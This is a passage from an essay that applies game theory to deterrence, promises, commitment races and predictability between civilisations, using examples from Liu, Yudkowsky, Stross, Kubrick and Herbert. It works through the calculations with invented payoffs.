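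The spiders secure peace by changing what the humans want. Suppose each side comes to value one unit of the other's payoff as much as w units of its own. If the other side defects in the assurance game with the payoffs used earlier, cooperating is worth 3w and defecting is worth 1 + w, so cooperating is better once w exceeds one half. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating is better whatever the other side does once w exceeds two thirds. Above these thresholds, neither side needs to predict the other's choice.

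This allows cooperation without knowing the other side's rule beforehand, but it requires access to their bodies, which civilisations light years apart would not have. A civilisation that learned of such a plan in advance might also consider it an attack, since the spiders alter the humans' minds without their consent.

### How likely retaliation must be

Deterrence leaves an attacker's desires alone and makes acting on them too dangerous. Suppose an attacker gains G if it escapes punishment and loses D if it does not. If p is the chance of retaliation, attacking is worth (1 − p)G − pD on average. This is less than nothing when

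p > G/(G + D).

If an attacker stands to lose nine times as much as it could gain, a chance of retaliation above 10 per cent deters it. *Collective deterrence as a classification problem* (2026) derives a threshold of this kind for an adversary facing a coalition whose institutions fix its response in advance. The more the adversary stands to lose, the wider the range in which deterrence works.

Korhonen estimates p for an interstellar attack. To avoid retaliation, the attacker must identify the right targets, hit them and permanently destroy the victim's ability to retaliate, and there must be no other civilisation willing and able to strike it in response. The chance that at least one of these four conditions fails is 18.5 per cent if the attacker is 95 per cent sure of each, and 34 per cent if it is 90 per cent sure of each. By the formula above, an 18.5 per cent chance of retaliation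 deters any attacker whose possible loss is more than 4.4 times its possible gain.

Those figures are probably too high, because a failed condition does not always lead to retaliation. Survivors might be unable to strike back or prefer to stay hidden. If only half of the failures led to retaliation, the possible loss would have to be nearly ten times the gain. But survivors could remain a danger for a long time. A population of five thousand growing by 1 per cent a year would reach seven billion in about 1,400 years. Korhonen gives a little over 700 years, which would require growth of about 2 per cent.

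Deterrence works less well against fear than against greed. Suppose the attacker thinks there is a chance r that its neighbour will destroy it if it does nothing, which would also cost it D. Retaliation then deters it only if

p > (G + rD)/(G + D).

If D is nine times G, the threshold rises from 10 per cent when r is zero to 55 per cent when r is one half. A civilisation certain that its neighbour will destroy it has nothing to lose by attacking, so no threat can deter it. Threats of retaliation therefore work best when the threatened civilisation also has good reason to believe that it will be safe if it doesn't attack.

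### The change of Swordholder in *Death's End*

Luo Ji eventually uses the threat of exposure to deter Trisolaris. He has nuclear bombs placed around the Sun so that the debris from their explosions can signal Trisolaris's position to the galaxy. He links the bombs to his heartbeat, so that they will explode if he dies, and threatens to shoot himself. The Trisolarans give way because exposure would lead another civilisation to destroy their planet.

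Light delay has little effect on this confrontation because the Trisolarans have filled Earth with sophons, which Whitman Cobb describes as proton-sized supercomputers that communicate instantly with Trisolaris. The sophons can watch everything humans do but cannot read their thoughts. The most famous case of deterrence in this fiction therefore depends on quick communication that civilisations light years apart would lack.

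Luo Ji becomes the first Swordholder, the one person who can order the broadcast. In *Death's End* (2010), the last novel of the trilogy, he has held the post for more than half a century. In the novel, the "degree of deterrence" is the enemy's estimate of the chance that the threat will be carried out, and it must exceed 80 per cent. It would be close to zero if humanity as a whole had to decide, since few people would vote to doom both worlds.

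A threshold of 80 per cent implies that G is four times D. That ratio would be strange for a civilisation with a safe home, but Trisolaris orbits three suns that will eventually destroy it, so its people have more to gain from taking Earth, and less to lose, than most civilisations would.

Humanity chooses Cheng Xin, an aerospace engineer known for her compassion, to succeed Luo Ji. The Trisolarans put Luo Ji's degree of deterrence at about 90 per cent and hers at about 10. If their loss from a broadcast, D, is 1 and their gain from attacking without triggering one, G, is 4, an attack has an expected value of −0.5 under Luo Ji and 3.5 under Cheng Xin. They attack minutes after the handover, and she does not order the broadcast.

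The Trisolarans correctly predict that Cheng Xin will not carry out her threat, because once it has failed she has no good reason to. The broadcast would endanger Earth as well as Trisolaris and would not undo the attack. As with Schelling's threats, deterrence requires a willingness to do something that will make no sense when the time comes. The public chose Cheng Xin because they trusted her not to destroy the world, and the Trisolarans attack for the same reason.

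Cheng Xin's predictability therefore causes the attack, because the Trisolarans know how she will decide and so can betray humanity safely. Humans could have avoided the attack by choosing someone more ruthless, but they would then have had to live with a person who might really end both worlds.

A distant human starship called Gravity also carries a transmitter, and it survives the Trisolaran attack meant to destroy it. Its crew and the crew of another ship vote to broadcast the position of Trisolaris, and an unknown civilisation destroys the planet a few years later. The Trisolarans were right about one person but misjudged p, the chance that anybody would retaliate. The retaliation comes too late to protect Earth, because deterrence depends on the attacker's estimate of p before it attacks.

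### Machines that retaliate

Handing the decision to a machine would remove the doubt about whether a person like Cheng Xin will act. In Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr Strangelove* (1964), the Soviet Union has built a doomsday machine that will make the Earth's surface uninhabitable if anyone attacks the country or tries to disarm the machine. The Soviet ambassador tells the Americans about it only after an American general has sent bombers without the president's permission. The Soviet government had planned to announce the machine the following Monday. One bomber reaches a target, and the machine goes off.

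The doomsday machine made Soviet retaliation certain, but it could not affect Ripper's estimate of the chance of retaliation because he did not know it existed. Dr Strangelove, the president's adviser, objects that a secret doomsday machine is pointless. Ripper had hoped that the prospect of Soviet retaliation would force the president to launch an all-out attack first. If he had known about the machine, he would have known that this plan could not lead to victory.

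*Noncooperative dynamics in election interference* (2019) cites Dead Hand, a Soviet system for launching a nuclear counterattack after a strike on the country, as a real example of a credible commitment. But Dead Hand became widely known only after the Soviet Union had collapsed. It might have ensured retaliation during the Cold War, but it could hardly have deterred Americans who had not heard of it.

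In Robert Wise's film *The Day the Earth Stood Still* (1951), a visitor called Klaatu lands in Washington with a robot, Gort, and publicly explains that several planets have created a police force of such robots to deter aggression. The robots patrol in spaceships and act automatically against any aggressor, including the civilisations that built them. Klaatu says nobody can revoke this power, and warns that the robots will burn Earth to a cinder if humans extend their violence to other planets.

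Like a court, the robots change the Prisoner's Dilemma by punishing defection. With the payoffs used earlier, a civilisation gains at most 2 by defecting. If punishment would reduce its payoff by 1,000, it has reason to cooperate as long as the chance of punishment is above 0.2 per cent. Because the robots are already on patrol, the victim does not have to send for help and wait for it to arrive.

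Civilisations under this system need to know only what rule the robots follow and that the robots can enforce it. They don't need to know one another's decision rules, which makes prediction much easier if there are many civilisations. But everyone's safety then depends on a single rule, and it is unclear how well the robots would distinguish aggression from an accident.

Humans have better evidence of the visitors' power than of the rule the robots follow. Earlier in the film, Klaatu stops electricity almost everywhere on Earth for half an hour, sparing hospitals and aircraft in flight. But humans have mainly his word that the robots always punish aggression and that nobody can stop them.

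One event in *The Day the Earth Stood Still* counts against the credibility of the robots' threat to retaliate. Klaatu has warned that the robot Gort could destroy the Earth, and after soldiers shoot Klaatu, Gort kills two guards. Helen Benson then stops Gort by repeating three words that Klaatu taught her. If a short command can halt one robot's retaliation, a potential aggressor might reasonably wonder whether another command could halt the rest.

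## Promises between civilisations in science fiction

A threat like Klaatu's loses its force if somebody else can call off the robots, and a promise is similarly weak if somebody can overrule the person who made it. Yudkowsky's novella *Three Worlds Collide* (2009) ends with a promise that fails in this way. He wrote the novella to illustrate points about ethics and rational conduct, so the characters spend much of the story explaining why they would trust or betray one another.

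A human ship commanded by Akon goes to look at an exploding star and meets ships from two alien species there. Ships in the story travel between stars through wormholes, and the three crews can talk without delay. But they are strangers, and each has only hours to decide what to do about the others.

### Lowered shields

In *The Baby-Eating Aliens (1/8)*, the opening chapter, the first alien ship could shut down the humans' shields and let the heat of a nearby nova kill them. The human pilot offers to put up a defence against this. The aliens have not put up a defence of their own, which Akon, the human commander, takes as a gesture of goodwill. He has the pilot prepare the defence but refuses to be the first to turn the meeting hostile.

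The pilot replies that the aliens' lowered shields are worth little as a gesture, because human technology is so much stronger that it could break any shield they raised. The aliens lose nothing by leaving their shields down, and they may persuade the humans to stay exposed. Like cheap talk, the gesture would suit an attacker as well as a friend. Akon has a better argument: the aliens sent a message when they could have fired before the humans noticed them. Even this doesn't rule out the pilot's other suspicion, that the aliens want to get human technology before they attack.

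The aliens reply, in a rough machine translation, that the humans have not attacked and therefore eat babies. The aliens, whom the crew name Babyeaters, have hundreds of children and eat nearly all of them once the children are old enough to talk and beg for their lives. Their word for "good" means eating children. They approve of the humans' restraint and assume that humans share the rest of their morality.

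### When the other side's gain is abhorrent

In *The True Prisoner's Dilemma*, humanity's partner wants only paperclips, which are worthless to humans. When a reader took the lesson to be "defect", Yudkowsky replied that he had not said he would defect.

MinibearRex's (2013) summary of the novella's second chapter, *War and/or Peace*, describes the crew's debate over the Babyeaters as a true prisoner's dilemma. But the Babyeaters' gain is worse than worthless to the humans, because peace lets the Babyeaters go on eating their own children.

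If humans hate the other side's gains enough, the dilemma disappears. Suppose A subtracts w times B's payoff from its own. With the payoffs used here, mutual cooperation is then worth 3 − 3w to A and mutual defection is worth 1 − w, so A prefers mutual cooperation only if w is less than 1. If w is greater than 1, A prefers mutual defection, and the two sides have no shared interest for a promise to protect. For paperclips, w is zero. The crew cannot agree on a value of w for the children, and Akon later says that they found both exterminating the Babyeaters and leaving them alone unacceptable.

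Understanding each other better does not help the three species in *Interlude with the Confessor*. Akon complains that they all have empathy and a sense of fairness, and that this only makes them "horrible by each others' standards".

### Who survives to reach the stars

Akon trusts the first aliens partly because he thinks no species could colonise space without understanding the Prisoner's Dilemma. The argument seems stronger later, when the ship's engineer discovers that any ship with a medium-sized stardrive can blow up a star. Akon reasons that a species that could not cooperate would have destroyed its own stars, so anybody he meets in space must be able to cooperate.

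This is a good reason to expect that a species' members have learned to live with each other. To see what it implies about their relations with strangers, suppose there are three kinds of species, in proportions invented for this example.

| Kind of species | Share of all species | Chance of reaching the stars | Share of those that reach the stars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates with everyone | 10% | 90% | 20% |
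| Cooperates only with its own kind | 40% | 90% | 79% |
| Fights itself | 50% | 1% | 1% |

Nearly all the self-destructive species are gone. But those that cooperate only with their own kind still outnumber those that cooperate with everyone by four to one, because both were equally likely to survive the danger. The ratio would change if attacking strangers also tended to get a species killed. That would require many earlier contacts between species, and none of the three species in the story seems to have met aliens before.

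The Babyeaters are a clear case of the second kind. Their wars used to end in extermination. In the last one, those who accepted the scientific method killed everyone who did not, and the survivors formed a single group with a strong taboo against war between tribes. The taboo does not cover outsiders. In most Babyeater science fiction, the aliens eat their children too and soon join the Babyeaters in one society. In a few stories, the aliens don't eat their children, and the Babyeaters have to exterminate them.

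Humans, by contrast, survived because most of them did not know how easy it was to blow up a star. Their physicists had discovered this and hidden it by publishing a value for a physical constant that was ten orders of magnitude too small. According to the textbooks, measuring the constant had taken a machine the size of a small moon, so nobody tried to check it. The Babyeaters had never hidden the true value, and at first contact they sent it to the humans with the rest of their archive. The crew that learned the method then used it on an inhabited system.

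Survival is also weak evidence if the danger is recent. The ship's psychologist guesses that the third species, the Superhappies, has been in space for only about 20 years. If every species with the weapon had a 1 per cent chance of destroying itself each year, 82 per cent would last 20 years.

### An offer that ignores who is stronger

The Superhappies share thoughts directly during sex and feel other beings' pain as their own. They have abolished pain, embarrassment and romantic unhappiness among themselves, and they find human life about as intolerable as humans find the Babyeaters'. They are far more advanced than humans or the Babyeaters.

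The Superhappies' spokeswoman, the Lady 3rd, proposes that all three species change. The Babyeaters would eat their children before the children became conscious. Humans and Babyeaters would both give up pain, embarrassment and romantic troubles. In return, the Superhappies would learn humour, make art that humans like and come to enjoy more complicated pleasures. To compensate the Babyeaters, humans and Superhappies would also have extra infants and eat most of them before they became conscious.

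Akon thinks that the Superhappies would have proposed the same terms if they had been the weaker side. He admits that humans had not considered compensating the Babyeaters for anything. A weak civilisation would most like a strong one to follow a rule that ignores who is stronger, and the two minds in "The Demiurge's Older Brother" try to agree on such a rule. But Akon is guessing how the Superhappies would behave if they were weak, because he has seen them make only one offer, from a position of overwhelming strength.

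The rule also does not require anyone's consent. The Lady 3rd expects the Babyeaters to refuse and plans to change them by force. When the human pilot says no, the psychologist doubts that refusing is an option. The Superhappies alone decide how much compensation is enough, because the others cannot reject an amount they consider too low.

A known rule of compromise also gives each side a reason to lie. Suppose two species must settle on a number between 0 and 100, and the rule is to meet halfway. A wants 40 and B wants 100, so the result is 70. If A claims to want 0, the result is 50, which is closer to the 40 A wants. The Superhappies say they never state what they don't believe, and would be bad at lying this way. Humans are good at it, so a rule that works well among Superhappies is easier to exploit once humans are included.

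### What the Superhappies infer from the humans

In *The Super Happy People*, the Lady 3rd asks which plan for the Babyeaters the humans currently prefer. Akon says they have no preference. She assumes he is hiding something discreditable and tells him she will take his silence into account. This is the reasoning behind unravelling, but her conclusion is wrong because Akon has nothing to disclose. The Confessor, an officer who guards the crew's sanity and has sworn never to command, explains that people who name a favourite too early become attached to it.

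She then asks why the humans have not disabled the Babyeater ship. Akon replies that it did not disable theirs, and she concludes that humans are "symmetrists". Soon afterwards she appeals to this symmetry when she asks the humans to end the suffering that causes her people pain. Akon had followed a narrow rule about not striking first, but she treats it as a general duty to return consideration. His one act of restraint is also consistent with a different motive. One reader of the chapter objected that humans were not symmetrists at all and that Akon had held fire only because of the Prisoner's Dilemma.

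Another reader argued by symmetry that if humans may remake the Babyeaters by force, a stronger species with other values may do the same to humans. This is an argument for choosing a rule before knowing who else is out there. In the story, the Superhappies arrive almost as soon as the crew begins to discuss what to do.

When the Lady 3rd asks for an answer to her offer, Akon says that he can decide but that other humans may decide differently. She asks whether he is an unusual human decision-maker, and he says not particularly. She replies that his decision then strongly indicates what the others will decide. Her reasoning resembles that of superrational players, who treat their own choice as evidence about similar players, except that she uses one stranger's choice as evidence about other strangers.

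A single case can justify only limited confidence. Suppose she starts by considering every possible share of human leaders who would accept to be equally likely. After one acceptance, Laplace's formula gives a two-thirds chance that the next leader would also accept, and a one-sixth chance that the next ten all would. She has also read a large human archive, which might justify more confidence if it showed that human leaders think alike.

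Her larger mistake is to sample only leaders. Earlier she had asked the Confessor whether he was the ship's true decision-maker. He said no and explained why he must not lead. He seems to have meant it, yet he takes command within hours. To predict the humans, she would have needed to know when they would remove a leader who had made an agreement.

### A ship that nobody had promised to spare

After Akon says he is inclined to accept, the Lady 3rd asks whether the humans are allied with the Babyeater ship, which had seen them first and held its fire. Akon says no before the Confessor can stop him, and the Superhappies destroy the ship. She explains that the Superhappies "owed them nothing and promised them nothing". Their negotiations with the Babyeaters had failed, and destroying the ship would help them reach the children sooner.

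The Superhappies have told no lie and broken no promise, but their honesty did not make them safe to be near. Even if an agent always keeps its promises, others cannot infer from this how it will act where it has promised nothing, and such an agent has a reason to promise sparingly. The Babyeaters could have predicted much more from the Superhappies' whole decision rule than from the fact that they keep promises. That rule put the children first, so the Babyeater crew might have worked out from it that they were in danger.

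An alliance with the humans might have saved the Babyeaters. They spare the humans when they could have killed them, and Akon regards this as a reason for humans to hold fire. But his reciprocity covers only what the two ships do to each other. He does not think he is obliged to protect the Babyeaters from a third party, or even to warn the rest of their species, and he tells the Lady 3rd that he won't.

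The humans have also promised less than she may think. Akon spoke only for himself and said he was "inclined" to accept. No human promised to keep the route to Earth open.

### The commander who would keep his word

Blowing up the star where the three ships met would protect humanity, but it would also cut the Superhappies off from the Babyeaters and leave the Babyeaters' children to die. Akon therefore accepts the offer. In the ending Yudkowsky calls the true one, the Confessor knocks Akon out with a stunner. The Confessor admits that Akon was sane, and that he acted because Akon was an honest man who would keep his word.

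The Confessor takes the ship back to Huygens, the human colony on the route to Earth, and has the crew blow up its star instead. The explosion kills the crew and most of the colony's 15 billion people. It also cuts off travel between humans and the Superhappies, who can still reach the Babyeaters. Humanity has in effect defected on a cooperator, keeping its own nature while leaving the Superhappies to save the Babyeaters' children.

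Losing the route prevents the Superhappies from retaliating, as great distance would. No other species knows that humans broke an agreement. This is therefore the last round for humanity, and a good reputation has no further use.

The Lady 3rd had judged Akon correctly, but his sincerity made the deception work, because the Superhappies could have questioned him for hours without catching him in a lie. She could rely on the agreement only if Akon meant what he said and nobody could overrule him before the humans had carried it out. If she was 95 per cent sure of each condition, and the two were independent, she could be only about 90 per cent sure that the humans would keep the agreement. That is far above the one third needed in the sequential dilemma with the usual payoffs, but just below the 91 per cent needed when betrayal would mean losing a planet.

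The Confessor breaks his own oath never to command. Until then, only custom seems to have upheld it, and he remarks that such rules exist only in people's minds. He abandons the oath when he believes that humanity would lose everything if he kept it. Even centuries of watching Confessors keep the oath would not have shown an observer whether they would keep it in such a case, because the earlier occasions may all have tempted them less.

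Threats fail in the same way. The president of Huygens threatens to destroy the ship unless its crew promises her nine hours to evacuate the planet. They intend to allow less than four hours, in case the Superhappies follow. Her Confessor stuns her before she can give the order.

One statement in this ending does persuade strangers quickly. The crew needs the colony to believe that everyone there is about to die, so it broadcasts the prediction as a bet, stakes nearly everything its members own, and marks it with emergency signatures that carry severe penalties for misuse. The bet would ruin the crew only if they were lying, because if the prediction is true they will be dead and have no use for the money. The evacuation begins at once. The Babyeaters' lowered shield was a weaker signal because they gave up nothing by lowering it, whatever they intended.

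### Money that outlasts its issuers

In Charles Stross's novel *Neptune's Brood* (2013), agreements depend little on any one person's honesty. Faster-than-light travel doesn't exist, and founding a colony around another star is so expensive that colonies begin deep in debt. They repay their debts over centuries, partly by founding colonies that owe them money in turn. These debts are in "slow money", a currency meant to outlast the governments that use it.

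A bank in a different system must countersign a transfer of slow money from another star before anyone can spend it. This exchange of messages limits payments to about a third of the speed of light. At that speed, a payment takes 30 years to cross 10 light years and 300 years to cross 100. At a discount rate of 1 per cent a year, the first payment would keep about 74 per cent of its value and the second about 5 per cent. Slow money therefore suits only very patient owners, such as Stross's artificial people, who can live for centuries.

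The countersignature guards against forgery and against spending the same money twice, but it cannot make a colony pay a debt. A colony that refuses to pay can expect to lose its credit and find it harder to trade with other stars. This penalty needs no fleet to enforce it, but it works only if the colony needs its trading partners and they agree on who has defaulted. Agreement may take decades, since the news has to reach them all.

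Much of the plot concerns a huge payment that was never completed because the colony of Atlantis fell silent. From light years away, it is hard to tell whether a colony has died or no longer wants to answer. Lenders who treat every silence as a default will punish the victims of disasters, but forgiving every silence gives debtors a reason to stop talking.

Promises are vulnerable in different ways in Stross and Yudkowsky. Stross's slow money survives dishonest people as long as the banks and their records endure, and it can take generations to settle because most debts can wait that long. The agreement in *Three Worlds Collide* depends on what one crew does within a day. Countersignatures would not have helped the Superhappies, because by the time they learned that the humans had broken the agreement, they had no way to reach them.

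### How much a story can prove

A story can refute a claim that something always works, because a counterexample needs only to be possible. Akon's case shows that cooperation can fail even when a representative is honest and his partner reads him correctly. The Superhappies are fictional, but human governments do remove leaders who have made unpopular agreements. Similarly, the Babyeaters show that a species can be peaceful among its own members and still be ready to exterminate strangers.

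Stories can't show how often such things would happen, because the author chooses both the circumstances and the outcome. Akon's trust in the first aliens turns out well because Yudkowsky wrote them to hold fire. Liu's strangers destroy a star that Luo Ji exposes, and Tchaikovsky's spiders make peace with people who attacked them. Counting such cases would measure novelists' tastes. The Superhappies can compose a film for an alien audience in seconds, yet they leave without guarding against a mutiny. A real civilisation with those abilities might have guarded against one, and the story would then have ended differently.

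Yudkowsky let his readers help decide whether humanity kept the agreement. He ended the fifth chapter with the Confessor swinging his stunner at an unnamed target, and had written two continuations. One would become the true ending only if a reader suggested it in the comments before the next day's instalment, and readers did. In that version the Confessor stuns Akon and humanity breaks the agreement. In the other he stuns the pilot, who has lunged forward in fury at the surrender, and the agreement stands. Akon is equally honest in both versions, and the Superhappies know the same things about him.

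## When predictability does harm

The Confessor could plan his mutiny because he knew that Akon would keep his word. Anyone who learns how an agent decides can use that knowledge to work against the agent as well as with it, and in some games the agent would do better if nobody knew.

### Demands on an agent that always yields

In the game of chicken, two drivers head straight for each other. A driver who swerves loses face, but if neither swerves, both crash. Suppose two civilisations claim the same empty star system, and each can either yield or insist on having all of it.

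| | B yields | B insists |
|---|---|---|
| A yields | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A insists | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

In a Prisoner's Dilemma, A does better by defecting whatever B does. In chicken, A should insist if B will yield, and yield if B will insist. If A thinks B will insist with probability p, yielding gives A 3 − 2p on average and insisting gives 4 − 4p, so A should insist whenever p is below one half.

If B publishes a rule of always yielding, A insists and B gets 1. B would do better to leave A in doubt. If A thought the chance that B would insist was above one half, A would yield, and if B still yielded, both would get 3.

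The harm comes from the particular rule B follows. If B's public rule is to copy A's choice, A gets 3 by yielding and 0 by insisting, so A yields. But this rule is harder to keep in chicken than in a Prisoner's Dilemma, where defecting is B's best reply to a defector. Once A has insisted in chicken, B gets 1 by yielding and 0 by insisting, so B has to bind itself to carry out its threat to insist.

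A bully can also use commitment to force others to give way. In *Strategic moves and commitment*, Collins describes a driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window, so the other driver has to swerve to avoid a crash. Similarly, the first civilisation to commit visibly to insisting gets 4, and the other gets 1. If both commit without knowing the other has done so, both get 0.

### Commitment races

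In *The "Commitment Races" problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) considers agents who choose only by the expected consequences of their actions. He calls them bullies, because they threaten anyone they expect to give in, and cowards, because they give in to credible threats however those threats arose. Each wants to commit before the others do. They would all benefit from first learning more about the world and each other, but an agent that waits may have to yield to one that has already committed.

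Kokotajlo explains that the outcome of this race depends on what each agent has learned about the other when it commits, not on which commits first by the clock. An agent could lose just by working out for itself what the other has probably committed to. The online post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* originally proposed that agents avoid this by not simulating each other until they have committed. Its author later found a potentially fatal flaw in the argument, but still thinks the scheme might stop a small overlap between two commitments from growing into a disaster.

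Light delay makes incompatible commitments more likely. If two civilisations are L light years apart and make their commitments less than L years apart, neither can know of the other's commitment when it makes its own. Suppose A and B each commit at a random time in the same 1,000 years. The chance that both commit without knowing of the other's commitment is 0.8 per cent if they are 4.2 light years apart, 19 per cent at 100 light years and 75 per cent at 500.

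Two civilisations whose commitments conflict could adopt a rule that the earlier commitment prevails. Relative motion would make the order ambiguous only if the commitments were made at nearly the same time. Civilisations 100 light years apart and moving at 30 kilometres a second relative to each other would disagree about the time between the commitments by less than four days. More seriously, either could give a false date, and the rule would encourage both to commit hastily.

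Even agents that want only a fair share can end up in conflict. Kokotajlo imagines two artificial agents that each bind themselves to punish bullies, years before they meet. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, while the other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution as its standard. When they meet, their commitments force them into war.

Suppose A and B are dividing 100 planets, each planet is worth 1 to whoever uses it, and B can use only 50. The Nash solution maximises the product of the two sides' gains, so each gets 50. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained, so A gets about 67 and B about 33. If A has committed to the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution and B to the Nash solution, each will see the other's fair claim as attempted extortion.

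Kokotajlo answers the objection that intelligent agents would foresee this by arguing that the pressure to commit early is strongest while they still know too little to commit wisely. He is not certain that the problem is big.

Economic models give some support to his worry. Pei's *Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining* (2025) analyses two players who can each pay a small cost to commit to a share of a prize. Incompatible demands destroy the prize. If the two play only once, any player who commits demands the whole prize.

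To see why, suppose A and B would each get half without commitments, and A considers committing to demand 60 per cent. If B is flexible, A gets 0.6. A could instead demand everything 60 per cent of the time and stay flexible otherwise, and it would then average 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. If B has committed to more than half, A's demand for 60 per cent always causes a conflict, while the mixed plan causes one only 60 per cent of the time.

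Pei finds a way to avoid this problem when the players bargain repeatedly and each division becomes the starting point for the next. If they are patient and can commit with little sacrifice, there are equilibria in which both demand half in almost every round. A player who demands everything will then usually meet a partner committed to half, and both lose that round's prize. Civilisations would need much more patience for this, since a round could take centuries.

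Other evidence is more hopeful. In an experiment reported in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (Chlass and Miettinen, 2025), people used the power to commit first, but less than theory predicts. *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* (Dutta) models players who can back down from a commitment but lose something by doing so. It finds that bargainers who are familiar with each other agree immediately, but civilisations at first contact would be strangers.

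### Known rules and known choices

In a game of pure conflict, one side's gain is always the other's loss, so neither side has any reason to help the other predict its moves. Suppose civilisation B has two colonies, worth 3 and 1, and a fleet that can guard only one. Civilisation A can attack one colony, and captures it if the fleet is at the other. If A knows which colony the fleet always guards, it takes the other one. B then loses 1 if the fleet guards the more valuable colony and 3 if it guards the less valuable one.

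B does best by choosing at random each time, guarding the larger colony with probability 3/4. A then gains an average of 3 × 1/4 = 0.75 by attacking the larger colony and 1 × 3/4 = 0.75 by attacking the smaller.

B can publish this rule without losing anything, since A cannot get more than 0.75 even if it knows the odds. If A also knew where the fleet was each time, it would attack the other colony and gain an average of 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 3 = 1.5, so B needs to hide the result of each draw. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that in every two-player game of pure conflict with finitely many options, each side has a strategy it can safely reveal in this way.

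A random rule is harder to check than a fixed one. If A sees the fleet at the larger colony once, it learns almost nothing about whether B chose at random. B must also draw its random numbers from something A cannot simulate, such as radioactive decay. Otherwise, A could predict every draw if it had an exact copy of B's decision-makers.

Mostly cooperative dealings can contain a game of pure conflict. In DiGiovanni and Clifton's war example, both countries want to avoid war, but one would benefit from finding the other's weak point, and the other would benefit from hiding it. B can have good reason to publish how it treats cooperators while keeping the location of its defences secret.

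### Ambiguity and the madman strategy

Governments sometimes keep their rules vague on purpose, because a rival can use a clear limit to judge how much it can get away with. Suppose B declares that it will retaliate if A takes more than 10 units of something they both want. A then takes exactly 10, because it expects no retaliation for that amount.

Now suppose B says nothing, and A thinks the limit is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 20. If A crosses it, A loses what it took and another 10 units. Taking x units gives A an average of

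x(1 − x/20) − 10(x/20) = x/2 − x²/20,

which is highest when x is 5. Ambiguity halves what A takes, but A now has a one in four chance of crossing the limit and provoking retaliation. With a declared limit, it had none. B would get the same result by announcing that it had drawn its limit at random from that range, so it does not have to hide its rule to gain this advantage.

Richard Nixon planned to use a more extreme kind of unpredictability during the Vietnam War. *Four Types of Madness Manuscript* (2019) quotes his plan to let North Vietnam hear that he was obsessed with communism, that nobody could restrain him when he was angry and that he had his hand on the nuclear button. He expected North Vietnam's leader, Ho Chi Minh, to be begging for peace within two days. This is the madman strategy, in which seeming mad can make a disastrous threat believable when an enemy doubts that a sane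 leader would carry it out.

In *Crazy like a Fox*, the political scientist Roseanne McManus tested this idea on many cases, using news reports to measure which leaders had a reputation for madness. She found that such a reputation harms general deterrence, which means discouraging challenges before a crisis begins. A 2017 LSE article about an earlier version of the research reports one result in the strategy's favour, on whether a challenged country responds in kind, but the other results suggested that seeming mad is a disadvantage.

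According to a commentary from Tufts University, McManus later found that the strategy may help during a crisis if the reputation is slight. Leaders who felt strongly about a single issue could also use the strategy to some effect. Donald Trump has praised unpredictability in foreign policy, but according to the commentary, his first-term attempts at coercion largely failed.

The abstract of a talk, CEIBS's *Crazy Like a Fox*, suggests why the effects are mixed. A reputation for madness makes threats more believable and promises of peace less so. Suppose giving in costs the target C and an attack costs it D. Let t be the chance of an attack if the target refuses, and s the chance if it gives in. The target should give in only if

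t − s > C/D.

In the invented figures below, C is a fifth of D, so the two chances must differ by more than 20 percentage points.

| The leader's reputation | Chance of attack if the target refuses | Chance of attack if it gives in | Target's better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sane | 20% | 2% | Refuse |
| Slightly mad | 40% | 10% | Give in |
| Very mad | 70% | 60% | Refuse |

A very mad leader is more frightening than a slightly mad one but has less influence, because the country being threatened can do little to make itself safer. If the threatened country could destroy the leader's country first, it would also have more reason to do so. An unpredictable civilisation would face the same danger from a neighbour that could strike first.

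### Rules that punish accidents

A rigid rule may also apply in cases its makers never wanted it to cover. The doomsday machine in *Dr Strangelove* responds to an attack ordered by one disobedient general in the same way as it would to an attack planned by a country.

Even a reliable warning system can be dangerous if real attacks are rare. Suppose B's system has a 0.1 per cent chance each year of reporting an attack that is not happening, and a 99 per cent chance of detecting a real one. If the chance of a real attack is 1 in 10,000 each year, about 91 per cent of alarms will be false. A machine that retaliated after every alarm would start a war whenever the alarm was false.

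If B waits until two independent systems both signal an attack, about 99 per cent of its alarms will be real, although it will miss about 2 per cent of attacks. The systems must be independent, because otherwise a natural event that looks like an attack might trigger both.

Human judgment can provide another check. In September 1983, Soviet satellites detected what appeared to be five American missiles on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it to be a false alarm. A machine that launched missiles on the satellites' warning would have started a nuclear war. But if officers are free to disbelieve a warning, retaliation is less certain, which weakens deterrence.

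The farther apart two civilisations are, the less they lose by being cautious. If B's response takes 100 years to reach A, spending another year checking the evidence barely weakens the threat. At an annual discount rate of 1 per cent, the extra year reduces the present value of the punishment A faces by about 1 per cent. B can therefore wait, provided an attack would not destroy its ability to respond.

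B also cannot list every emergency in advance, and a general exception would let it call anything an emergency. B could instead be allowed to break the rule if it pays A a fixed amount. With the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs used earlier, B normally gains 2 by defecting on a cooperator. If it had to pay A 4 units to defect, it would defect only when an emergency raised that gain above 4. A would then end up with the 4 from B instead of the usual 3 from mutual cooperation. For A to rely on this, B would have to leave the payment somewhere A could collect it.

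### Prescience in *Dune*

Better foresight should reduce mistakes caused by uncertainty, but Peden's *Prisoners of Prophecy* uses Frank Herbert's *Dune* novels to argue that it can also trap people. Some of Herbert's characters have prescience, an extraordinary awareness of what each choice would probably lead to, though they don't see a fixed future.

Peden imagines a single meeting between the hero, Paul Atreides, and Thallo, a being with the same powers. If only one fights, he rules alone. If both cooperate, they rule jointly, and if both fight, they start a galactic war. Peden gives them the preferences of a Prisoner's Dilemma, so both fight.

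Fighting is also the better choice for ordinary people with the same preferences, so prescience does not create this first trap. Prescience does matter if Paul and Thallo will meet ten times and both foresee from the start that the tenth meeting will be the last. They then have reason to fight every time, as in any repeated dilemma with a known last round. With the usual payoffs, each gets 10 in total instead of the 30 each would get by cooperating throughout.

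Peden adds that human forecasting is a weaker form of prescience, so it could lead to similar disasters. Suppose A and B are 100 light years apart and both know that A's star will die in year 10,000. If A starts cheating in year 9,800, B's response cannot reach A before the star dies. The last 200 years therefore work like a final round, and the same reasoning can undermine cooperation in all earlier years.

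However, Paul and Thallo are trapped only because they know when their dealings will end and can also make a new choice each time. If each had bound himself to cooperate with anyone bound by the same rule, and each could see that the other had done so, knowing the end date would do no harm.

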